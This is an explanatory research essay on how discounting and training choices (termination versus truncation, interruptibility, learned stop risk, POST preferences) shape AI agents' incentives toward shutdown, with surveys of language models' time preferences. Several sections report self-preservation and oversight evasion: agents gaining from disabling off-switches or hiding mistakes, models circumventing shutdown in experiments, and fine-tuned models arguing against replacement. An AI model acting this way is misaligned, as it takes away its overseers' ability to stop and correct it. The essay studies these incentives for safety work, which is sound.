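Impatience safeguards the off-switch only when it comes from preference, because an agent that is impatient by preference has no risk to remove. If the second agent disabled its switch, it would value the honest work at the full 12 units. It would no longer be hasty, but its operators would lose control of it.

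Operators might instead respond to the shortcut by shutting agents down more often. If this adds 5 percentage points to each agent's risk of shutdown per step, the honest work is worth only about 1.5 to either agent, and both have even more reason to take the shortcut.

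## How does training tell an agent that it may be stopped?

Whether an agent's values include the risk of a stop can depend on a single flag in its training code. The flag is part of the standard update rule, which estimates the value V(s) of a state s from the next reward r and the value of the next state s′. After each step, the program computes a target

y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

and moves its estimate of V(s) part of the way towards y. The flag d is 1 if no further reward can follow, and 0 otherwise.

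Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step, the update rule uses γ = 0.99, and operators stop 1% of runs after each step. The designer can mark these stops in two ways:

- *Termination* means that no further reward exists. The target for a stopped step is then just 1, while the other 99% of targets are 1 + 0.99V. The estimate settles where V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99V, at about 50.
- *Truncation* means that only the recording stopped. The target for a stopped step is then 1 + 0.99V, the same as for any other step. The estimate settles where V = 1 + 0.99V, at 100.

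The two agents have had the same experiences, but marking stops as termination in training lowers the total discount factor to 0.9801, while marking them as truncation leaves it at 0.99. An agent that could disable its off-switch would therefore gain about 50 units by doing so if it was trained with termination, and nothing if it was trained with truncation.

With a reward of −1 per step, the learned values are −50 and −100, so termination gives the agent a reason to try to be stopped.

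### Time limits

The distinction became well known through work on time limits. Engineers often cut off training episodes after a fixed number of steps and restart the agent elsewhere to give it more varied experience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2017) points out that programs commonly treated these cut-offs as real endings. It recommends treating a time limit as termination only if the limit is part of the task, in which case the agent should also be able to see how much time is left. If the limit exists only for training, the program should keep counting the estimated value of the next state. The paper adds that this applies to any early stop that the environment didn't cause.

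One experiment compared truncation and termination in a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move subtracted 1 from the reward, and each run lasted at most three steps. With truncation, the agent learned to head for the goal worth 50, however far away it was. With termination and a visible clock, it went to the closest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed where it was. With termination and no clock, it always set off for the closest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time.

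The difference was larger for a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for hopping forward. With termination after 300 steps and a visible clock, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, because the fall that followed no longer mattered. With truncation, it learned from runs of only 200 steps to keep hopping for at least a million.

An agent that can't see the clock experiences a time limit as a chance that the run will end at any moment, and this chance depends on the agent's own behavior. In Pardo and colleagues' example, an agent that spends a whole run of T steps in its starting state finds that the run ends there once in T steps. With T = 100, it would learn that this harmless state carries a 1% risk of ending the run, while an agent that always leaves the state at once would learn that it carries none.

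Truncation also requires a good estimate of V(s′). If operators stop every run in which a robot enters a certain room, the program never observes what would have happened there, so its estimate is only a guess. Pardo and colleagues suggest starting runs from widely varied states, which would help if some runs began inside the room.

### What the software does

Gym, OpenAI's library of training environments, used to report every ending with one flag called "done". According to the Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide*, this meant programs couldn't tell a completed task from an expired time limit. Since version 0.26, Gym has reported termination separately from truncation, such as by a time limit, and its successor, Gymnasium, does the same. The guide's formula leaves out the next state's estimated value only after termination. *rl-triton* (2026), a library that runs such calculations on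 graphics processors, follows the same rule, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction the most consequential implementation detail.

The opposite mistake is to keep the next value after a real ending. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the most common one-line bug in calculating returns and says it teaches the agent "fake continuation values". For example, the delivery robot would learn to take the fast, dangerous road if its programmers marked fatal crashes as truncation.

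The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* defines termination as reaching an end state in the environment, such as success, failure or a fall. Truncation is a stop for an external reason, such as a time limit or a robot going out of bounds. Neither set of examples includes an off-switch. An operator's decision to press one seems external, so a programmer who follows the definition would probably choose truncation, and the agent would learn nothing from the press. But if the button is an object in the simulated world, the press could reasonably count as termination. A programmer choosing between the two to get accurate value estimates could therefore determine the agent's attitude to shutdown without meaning to.

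### Interruptions that override the agent's actions

Operators may also want to take control for a while and then let the agent carry on. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. If the robot learns from these interventions as if they were part of its task, it has more reason to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

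Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own actions. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on its learning rule. Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s:

| Learning rule | Target | Effect of a forced action |
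|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ | None on the value of earlier actions |
| Sarsa | r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken next | Changes the value of the action before it |

In one of their examples, γ is 0.5 and the agent can get a reward of 0.9 per step by staying in one state. It can also get 1 per step by visiting a second state, where its operators interrupt it at least half the time and force it to take an action that gives no reward. Staying has a discounted return of 1.8. Visiting the second state has a return of 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 with them. Q-learning still learns to visit the second state, while Sarsa learns to avoid it.

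A small change fixes Sarsa. After an interruption, the program calculates the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. The proofs for both rules require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so operators can't interrupt it on every request from the start. The probability that a request leads to an interruption has to rise slowly towards 1. Orseau and Armstrong prove a similar result for an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. AIXI isn't a good candidate for this agent because it doesn't explore enough.

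These guarantees don't cover permanent shutdown. Q-learning's updates don't depend on what operators forced the agent to do, but they do depend on where the agent ended up. If a stop leads to a state marked as termination, even the best action there is worth zero, so the agent learns that stopping loses reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, similarly notes that the solution relies on overriding the agent's actions instead of holding it in place. It also lists policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely if high rewards followed them, as not safely interruptible, although a simple change sometimes helps.

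An agent that ignores interruptions may also fail to prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that its operators interrupt for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The operators would want it to leave its tasks in a safe state beforehand, but an agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted again has no reason to do so. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

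### Learning the risk of a stop

Other methods are designed to teach the agent what gets it stopped. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) considers an observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, who gets more annoyed with each mistake and may end the ride. Each mistake adds an amount to the observer's annoyance that the agent can't see, and the chance of a stop rises with the total along an S-shaped curve. For example, if the chance is 1% per step before any mistakes, a mistake that adds 2 raises it to about 7%, and a second one raises it to about 35%.

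The agent estimates the costs from both the steps where the observer stops it and the steps where the observer lets it continue. It then uses its estimated chance of continuing at each step as the discount factor for that step. In the example, this factor would fall from 0.99 to 0.93 and then to 0.65. Where the agent is unsure of a cost, it assumes a low one, which encourages it to explore.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the method in a driving game, where the agent earned reward for overtaking. In one version, collecting coins secretly annoyed the passenger. In another, five people marked the points in recorded drives where they would have stopped the car, and a model trained on their 512 stops played the passenger. There were also four simplified Atari games with hidden costs. The table gives average rewards over five training runs:

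| Task | Ignores stops | Fixed penalty per stop | Learned risk | Learned risk, fixed discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, coins | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Driving, modeled human stops | 4.9 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Space Invaders | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| Asterix | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

In the last column, the agent could still see the estimated cost but didn't use it to discount. It did worse on every task, so the varying discount seems to have helped. The differences in Asterix are no larger than the variation between runs.

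In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the designer specifies the risk instead of estimating it from real stops. Each violation of a limit, such as too much force on a joint, lowers a continuation probability α, which multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor. If an agent earns 1 unit of reward per step, with γ = 0.99, a single violation with α = 0.9 lowers its expected discounted reward from 100 to 90. With γ = 0.9, the fall would be from 10 to 9, so the more patient agent loses ten times as much from the same violation.

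The continuation probability doesn't have to correspond to a real stop. In one version of the method, the simulation continues after a virtual ending, but rewards no longer count. This version trained a simulated human body with 90 muscles to walk roughly as realistically as a specialized reference method did. It produced its most realistic walk after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for the reference method.

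### Better conduct or fewer stops

Tennenholtz and colleagues say that avoiding termination and maximizing reward are "aligned", because an agent that lasts longer can collect more reward. That is true of the agent's own reward, but the passenger may want something else. A driving agent can avoid being stopped by driving better, hiding its mistakes or disabling the stop button. All three lower the estimated risk of being stopped and raise the discount factor. In the driving game the agent could only change lanes, so the experiment couldn't show which method a more capable agent would choose.

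Even without access to the button, an agent can avoid stops by not doing its task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a supervisor stopped a simulated lunar lander if it came down too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground.

Pronovost and colleagues explain that the result depends on how much the interventions reveal about how to do the task. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the agent takes any action but the best one, the agent can avoid every intervention only by doing the task perfectly, but if the supervisor intervenes only against one particular mistake, many useless policies also avoid every intervention. They got the lander to land by starting from a policy that already contains some information about the task, and penalizing the agent both for departing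 from that policy and for being stopped.

The same penalty might discourage tampering, provided that the original policy almost never touches the off-switch. Pronovost and colleagues didn't test this. It would also be weaker protection than a rule that removes the incentive, since a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty. (Some researchers instead design the rewards so that the agent is neutral about shutdown.)

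### Language models

The flag for termination or truncation matters only if the program estimates the value of the next state. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to solve math problems with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares the scores of several answers to the same question. GRPO doesn't estimate the values of states, so there is no next value to keep or remove. A cutoff affects training through the score given to the unfinished answer.

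In this setup, each token (a word or part of a word) is a step. The model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the baseline uses γ = 1, so a correct answer counts as much after 2,000 tokens as after 200. The length limit is 786, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, depending on the problems. If the model reaches the limit, a checking program scores the text written so far, so an unfinished solution gets 0, as it would under termination. Unlike Pardo and colleagues' agents without a clock, however, the model receives the whole text so far as input, so it can in principle infer how close it is to a fixed limit.

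Cutting conversations off early can also teach a model to explore less. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) tested this by ending some conversations at the third turn of a possible ten. The more conversations the researchers cut short, the less credit the model's early exploratory steps received.

If operators stop a language model agent partway through a training task, giving the run a score of 0 would make whatever led to the stop less likely in future, including behavior the operators had no objection to. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving stopped runs out of the data can also bias training. For example, suppose a risky action gains 1 unit half the time and loses 1 unit otherwise, for an average of zero. If operators always step in just before the loss and training discards those runs, the action appears to gain 1 unit every time.

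Ayoub and colleagues used discounting for a different purpose, to shorten a model's reasoning. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token of reasoning. For γ close enough to 1, they prove that the best policy uses the fewest tokens among the most accurate policies. A lower γ can reduce accuracy. Suppose one way of reasoning is right 90% of the time and takes 1,000 tokens, and another is right 88% of the time and takes 300. The longer one has the higher expected discounted reward at γ = 0.99999 (0.891 against 0.877), but the shorter one does at γ = 0.9999 (0.854 against 0.814).

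The table gives some of their results:

| Model and test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
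| Phi-4, Olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter across all the tests. Accuracy stayed equal partly because Ayoub and colleagues considered only values of γ that kept training accuracy at least as high as without discounting. The apparent gain on AIME is weak evidence because that test has only 30 problems. The models are small and no longer recent, so the reduction in length may differ for current ones.

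Here γ expresses a preference for brevity. Nobody stopped these models at random, whereas γ = 0.9999, read as a survival probability, would mean about a 10% chance of being cut off during 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Ayoub and colleagues also left the final answer and the formatting reward undiscounted, though a real risk of being cut off would apply to both. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, partly because the model sometimes shortened the answer itself, for instance by dropping zeros from long numbers.

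## Can an agent's expectations be read off its discount rate?

Ayoub and colleagues explain why they set γ below 1, but someone who can only watch an agent make choices has to guess the reason. Suppose an agent is indifferent between 60 units now and 100 units after ten steps. Its discount factor is about 0.95, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.6. But γ = ρ(1 − p), so the agent could be impatient and expect to run forever (ρ = 0.95, p = 0), or fully patient and expect a 5% chance of shutdown per step (ρ = 1, p = 0.05). Many combinations in between fit equally well. More choices of the same kind would make the estimate of γ more precise, but they couldn't separate ρ from p, because there is one equation with two unknowns. Economists call this an *identification problem*.

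In reinforcement learning, an engineer may also lower γ just to make learning stable. The agent then acts as if it were impatient without anyone intending it to, and its γ reflects neither a preference nor a belief. If every target in the standard update rule is too high by a small amount e, each estimate inherits the error in the next one, and the estimated value ends up too high by e/(1 − γ), which is 20e at γ = 0.95 and 1,000e at γ = 0.999. Fedus and colleagues capped their highest discount factor to keep learning stable.

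The training record can sometimes show why an engineer chose a particular discount factor. Suppose an agent acts once a second with γ = 0.95, and its engineer speeds it up to two actions a second. If the engineer chose 0.95 to represent a 5% risk per second, they would raise γ to about 0.975. If they chose it because training worked well, they would probably leave it at 0.95, and the agent would then discount by almost 10% per second.

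Programs that learn goals from human choices face a similar difficulty. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and expect them to keep her healthy. A common learning method assumes that people choose only for immediate rewards. The paper proves that if people also choose for the rewards they expect later, and the program compares single steps, the reward it learns for each state is the state's long-run value plus a constant. Collecting more comparisons doesn't fix this, because the method has no separate term for expectations. An estimate of γ also doesn't separate an agent's expectations from its preferences.

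### Four tests

To separate ρ from p, a researcher has to change something that affects only one of them. The table shows how three agents with γ = 0.95 should respond to four such changes, if they know their risk and it is constant. Each number is what a later reward of 100 units is worth to the agent now, except in the row about paying to remove the risk.

| Situation | Impatient (ρ = 0.95, p = 0) | Expects shutdown (ρ = 1, p = 0.05) | Some of each (ρ = 0.975, p ≈ 0.026) |
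|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in ten steps, nothing changed | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Agent learns that nobody will stop it for ten steps | 60 | 100 | 78 |
| Agent learns that its risk is 5% per step | 36 | 60 | 46 |
| Reward counts even if the agent has ended | 60 | 100 | 78 |
| Most it would pay to remove the risk for good, if it earns 1 per step | 0 | Any finite amount | 20 |
| Reward in 100 steps | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

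A researcher who changes the stated risk of shutdown should try telling the agent that it is safe and, separately, that it faces a 5% risk. The first announcement affects only an agent that expected a shutdown, and the second has no effect on an agent that already expected a 5% risk. An agent that responds to neither may not have understood or believed them. Asking it how likely it is to be running in ten steps would help to check.

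*Rewards that outlast the agent.* This test works only if the agent cares about what happens after it ends. If it places no value on anything after that, it won't respond to such rewards and will look impatient even if it isn't. The test can also separate fear of shutdown from distrust of whoever promised the reward, since the agent would lose the reward if the promise were broken, whether or not it was shut down.

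The most reward an agent would give up to remove the risk of shutdown lets us calculate both its time preference, ρ, and the chance of shutdown it expects at each step, p. Suppose γ = 0.95 and the agent receives 1 unit per step, so its future with the risk is worth 20 units. If it would give up at most 30 to remove the risk, its future without the risk must be worth 50, so ρ is 0.98 and p is about 3%. The operators should offer the reduction in risk themselves, for instance as a guaranteed longer run. Otherwise, an agent might refuse to tamper with its off-switch because it dislikes tampering, and a researcher could mistake that for impatience.

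Comparing short and long delays reveals nothing when the risk is known and constant, as the last row shows, but it helps if the agent is unsure of its risk. Under the prior that produces hyperbolic discounting, an agent that values the reward at 60 with a ten-step delay values it at 13 with a 100-step delay, rather than the 0.6 implied by a known, constant risk. But an agent could also discount hyperbolically by taste, so the researcher should wait 100 steps and then repeat the ten-step question. An agent that has lowered its estimate of the risk because it survived would now value the reward at 92, while one that applies the same discount curve afresh would still value it at 60.

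An agent whose engineer chose γ to keep learning stable would respond like the impatient agent in every row. The tests can therefore show whether an agent expects to end, but not whether anyone intended its impatience. An agent that learns only by trial and error can't read an announcement, so a researcher would have to change how often its runs end and let it learn from the difference.

### People who doubt the payment

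Researchers who study people usually try to remove the risk of non-payment instead of measuring it. They often delay the earlier payment as well, so that both payments require some trust. Cavatorta and Groom (2019), in *Hyperbolic discounting in the absence of credibility*, point out that this deals only with doubts that are equally strong at every delay. If people trust a payment in a year less than a payment in a month, the remaining doubt still looks like impatience. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger tried to strengthen trust by paying students through their university's mail system.

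Doubt can also bias the estimate downwards. In Cavatorta and Groom's model, a person expects a promised payment to shrink at some uncertain rate before it arrives, perhaps through theft or fees. In one of their illustrations, the mean shrinkage is 4% per period and the person's pure time preference is 1%. An experimenter who assumes that everyone trusts the payment would then measure these discount rates at short delays:

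| Risk aversion (0 means neutral) | Measured discount rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 1.1 | 0.6% |

At a risk aversion of 1, doubt about the payment has no effect on the measured rate, because an extra 1% on the promised sum is worth as much to the person after the payment has shrunk as before. Above 1, the doubt makes the person look more patient than they are. Both results depend on the payment shrinking gradually. A shutdown would take the whole reward, so its probability multiplies the entire benefit and risk aversion can't cancel it in the same way.

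Data from people show how much a discount rate leaves open to interpretation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the Kirby questionnaire, which contains 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. A hyperbolic discounting model fitted to the answers gave k = 0.013 per day for a control group and k = 0.025 for people dependent on heroin. A payment of $100 in 30 days was therefore worth about $72 to the control group and $57 to the heroin-dependent group.

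The patients might have been more impatient, less trusting or less sure of living to collect the money. The risk of death is again too small to explain much of the gap, since even a 10% chance of dying within a year is a hazard of only about 0.0003 per day. But the questionnaire has no question about how likely the payment is to arrive, so the answers can't separate impatience from distrust. The groups may also have differed in other ways, such as income.

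People who doubt that a delayed reward will arrive tend to discount it more steeply, but this doesn't show that doubt causes the discounting, because impatient people might be more distrustful to begin with. Researchers could rule out that explanation by making the reward less credible to a randomly chosen group.

### Language models' choices about money

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) asked 16 language models released between May 2024 and November 2025 to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. It asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of the repetitions. The choices implied annual interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

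These rates were fairly stable. On a scale where 1 means a model's choices all fit a single rate, the models scored between 0.75 and 0.98, and newer ones tended to score higher. When the prompt specified an interest rate, the 15 models that Fish and colleagues could still test chose in line with it at least 94% of the time on average. Giving the user one of 36 names made no significant difference to the six models tested this way, although a name is a much smaller change than a new way of asking the question.

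Still, the rates don't measure how long a model expects to run. The user gets the money whether or not the model is still there, so expecting to be switched off tomorrow would give a model no reason to prefer the earlier payment. Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices implied a rate of 7.4% a year. Read as a hazard rate, that would mean an expected lifetime of about 13.5 years, but Google had deprecated the model before Fish and colleagues could run their test with specified interest rates. The models more plausibly arrived at rates of this size by comparing the later sum with what $100 could earn in the meantime, as a financial adviser would.

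Another kind of expectation may have affected the results. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was especially impatient over one month. Fish and colleagues say this would fit a model expecting some cost of switching to the later payment. If so, its apparent impatience partly reflects a belief about the user's circumstances.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the Kirby questionnaire to several models, including two small ones from the Qwen3 family with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the Qwen3 models, they also raised the later sum step by step, to as much as 20 times the immediate one, and looked for the point where the answer switched. In some runs the model wrote out its reasoning first:

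| Respondent | Method | k per day | Questions with a switch point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human controls | Standard | 0.013 | |
| Claude, Gemini | Standard | 0.0016 | |
| Qwen3 4B | Standard | 0.0025 | |
| | Adjusted sums | 0.018 (median) | 26 of 27 |
| | Adjusted sums, with reasoning | 0.037 (median) | 10 of 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | Standard | 0.0016 | |
| | Adjusted sums | 0.057 (median) | 8 of 27 |
| | Adjusted sums, with reasoning | 0.046 (median) | 12 of 27 |

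Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that models discount several times less steeply than humans. That holds for the standard questionnaire, but with adjusted sums both Qwen3 models had a higher median k than the human controls did on the standard version. The results are also hard to reconcile with those of *EconEvals*. With k = 0.0016, $100 in a year is worth about $63 now. At the 5% annual rate typical of *EconEvals*, it is worth $95. The studies used different questions and probably different versions of Claude and Gemini, but a gap this large suggests that the models don't apply one discount rate everywhere.

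Some individual answers were impossible to defend. Qwen3 4B turned down $620 in a week for $31 today. Fear of not being around to collect would explain this only if the model put its chance of lasting the week below 5%. In another case, its written reasoning favored the immediate payment in almost the same words at $924 and at $925, but its final answer changed from "now" to "later".

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also told the models to answer as heroin-dependent patients. On the standard questionnaire, this raised k by a factor of about 1.6, roughly matching the difference seen in people. But when Qwen3 8B reasoned before answering, it chose the later payment in 22 of 27 questions and wrote about practicing self-control during recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. It seems to have reproduced what people write about recovering from addiction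 rather than how patients choose. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) similarly warns that such personas can bias a model's behavior and that models are limited substitutes for people.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the premium for waiting, and found that most models, including several that reason before answering, didn't respond as discounting predicts. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries. The models were mostly at the patient end, but four of them had a discount factor above 1, which means that they valued later money more than earlier money, a preference that no risk of ending could produce.

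A model may also answer on behalf of an imagined person. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between a few cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. When asked how it knew its answer, it wrote that it had no personal preferences and had estimated a discount rate typical of people in such experiments. Models' explanations of their own behavior can be wrong, as Qwen3's contradictory answers show, but this one fits the results with personas.

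### Deadlines and expected continuation

A model's response to a stated risk can be tested only if the model can take account of when things end. In another experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models 960 prompts each about an investment that would pay either $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. Most prompts also stated a time horizon, and when it was between one and five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

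Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the $20,000 in almost all of these cases. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied most closely, chose it only about half the time, and its choice depended almost entirely on which option came first. Order also affected some stronger models when the prompt gave no horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 94% of the time if it came second and 17% if it came first. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 96% and 92%.

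Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models follow a crude rule of taking the early payment for any horizon under ten years. But correct reasoning would give the same cutoff between one and ten years, because the later payment arrives after ten. The smaller Claude models provide better evidence for a crude rule, because they became sensitive to order again at horizons of 20 and 50 years, where both payments would arrive in time.

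These results suggest that several recent models can use a stated endpoint. However, the endpoint applied to the investment, and neither Rios-Sialer and colleagues nor Fish and colleagues varied how long the model itself could expect to keep running. A study could do this with points in a long task. Some prompts would state a 5% risk per step that the operators will stop the model, and others would state no risk. In half of each group, points would still count after a stop. For 100 points in ten steps, the predictions are:

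| | Fully patient model | Impatient model (ρ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 100 | 60 |
| 5% risk, points still count | 100 | 60 |
| 5% risk, points lost | 60 | 36 |

A model could pass this test just by doing the arithmetic in the prompt, so passing would show that it understands risk but not how much risk it expects when the prompt mentions none. To measure that, researchers could add a version with no statement about risk and find which stated risk leads to the same choices. For example, if a fully patient model in that version values 100 points ten steps away the same as 78 points now, it is behaving as if it expected a risk of about 2.5% per step.

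Researchers could also ask models about risk directly. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) asks models to choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, and to give their confidence and a short explanation. The questionnaire would need one more line to ask how likely each payment is to arrive.

Researchers could also look for an agent's expectations inside the model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the internal signal for the time horizon is clear at the end of the user's message, before the signal for the model's choice has separated into "early" and "late". By adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, they raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. If researchers could find a similar signal for the model's own expected lifetime, they could alter it and see whether the model's choices changed. But the horizon in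 these experiments came from the prompt, so the results aren't evidence that a model represents its own chance of shutdown.

### Why resisting shutdown doesn't reveal a discount rate

A model's behavior when it faces shutdown seems a poor substitute for questions about money in measuring its patience, because the instructions can change that behavior so much. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, three models usually got around a shutdown, but the results depended heavily on the prompt. Grok 4 often resisted even when instructed to comply, and Thorstad reports that it still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. When the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, the figure fell to 2%.

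None of these changes affected how many problems were left or how soon they would come, so the fall is hard to explain by how much Grok 4 valued later problems. It is easier to explain if the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and the final version settled which took priority. Thorstad adds that this was a single task in which continuing did no significant harm.

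According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), researchers at Palisade, which ran the experiment, suggested that the behavior could also come partly from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. A model rewarded for completing tasks may learn to get past obstacles, including a shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* therefore treats such behavior as a possible side effect of pursuing goals competently, not as evidence of a survival drive.

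Training on text can produce similar behavior without any rewards. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), models were trained on single replies that treated continued operation as worth preserving. Another model then discussed shutdown or replacement with them in 36 scenarios, for up to eight turns each. The trained models argued against being replaced, citing unfinished work and the context they had built up. One of these conversations scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although the model did not refuse to shut down or deceive anyone. These models had learned an argument about the future from training that used no discount factor.

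Prompt wording can have a similar effect. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while prompts that constrained the answer reduced it in most. The paper attributes such language to patterns in human writing about survival. This plausibly explains what models say in conversation, but it less fully explains experiments in which models take actions to finish a task.

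Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, cites work by Potter and colleagues on models that act to preserve *another* model. Discounting its own later rewards gives a model no reason to do that, unless it expects the other model to help it. Davaripour also asked a very small model to choose between accepting a shutdown and leaving a process running, and warns that a preference for leaving the process running doesn't show a motive for self-preservation.

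Even if a model did resist shutdown to earn later rewards, we could infer little about its patience from that. Suppose a shutdown would keep a model from solving its next three problems, each worth 1 unit of reward, starting one step from now. The discounted loss is about 0.9 units at γ = 0.5 and 2.9 at γ = 0.99, so both models have a reason to resist if resisting takes almost no effort.

Researchers could learn more by varying how many problems are left and how much a model must give up to continue. With 100 problems left, the loss is still only 1 unit at γ = 0.5, but about 63 at γ = 0.99, so a patient model should give up far more to continue when the list is long. If the prompt also makes clear that nothing else will stop the model, the results would measure ρ alone, not p. If the length of the list made no difference, the model could be very impatient or could just be following the instruction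 to finish.

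## Can rewards be discounted so that an agent is neutral about shutdown?

An agent that is neutral about shutdown would give up nothing to keep running, however much reward it had left to earn. Lowering γ makes later rewards count for less when the agent compares a short run with a long one, but it doesn't make the agent neutral. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that don't make this comparison. Such agents violate Completeness, the assumption in Thornley's earlier theorems that an agent can rank any two prospects.

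### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley calls a run that ends in shutdown a *trajectory*, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent has *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST) if

1. it has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
2. it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

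"Preference" here describes only behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Take the agent that can discover up to 5 facts in a short run or a long one. If it satisfies POST, it always chooses 4 facts over 3 in a short run and 5 over 2 in a long run. But it chooses at random between 3 facts in a short run and any number in a long run.

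An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, and adding a third fact to the long run doesn't give it one. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. It differs from indifference, because an agent that was exactly indifferent between the two options would prefer the long run once it included a third fact. People seem to have such gaps too. Someone torn between two very different careers often stays torn when one employer offers slightly more money.

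### From POST to neutrality

Thornley argues that such an agent need not choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, because outside training its options are almost never single trajectories. They are *lotteries*, which give each possible length some probability. Resisting makes an early shutdown less likely than allowing it does, but neither option rules out any length. A competent agent shouldn't give any length a probability of exactly zero, because if it did, no later evidence could change its mind. Both options therefore cover the same set of lengths, and POST permits a preference between them.

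The argument that the agent will allow shutdown has four steps:

1. *From trajectories to lotteries.* An agent that satisfies POST has preferences only between lotteries that cover the same lengths. This step requires that its preferences never run in a circle, and that it prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. It also requires a condition that rules out arbitrary preferences between lotteries whose lengths partly overlap.
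2. *No payment without a preference.* If an agent lacks a preference between several results, it won't pay to make one of them more likely. Thornley's example is an ice cream shop where a wheel picks the flavor. A customer with no preference among the flavors wouldn't bribe the server to bias the wheel.
3. *Neutrality.* Together, these imply that the agent never pays to shift probability between lengths. If one option is at least as good as another in runs of every possible length, and better in runs of at least one length, the agent always chooses it.
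4. *Shutdown.* Resisting almost always uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goals. There is then a way of allowing shutdown that is better by the standard in step 3. If the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one, it won't resist.

In Thornley's example, an agent wants paperclips, and resisting shutdown means making one fewer at the first step:

| | Allow | Resist |
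|---|---|---|
| Chance that the run lasts one step | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the run lasts two steps | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips in a one-step run | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips in a two-step run | 3 | 2 |
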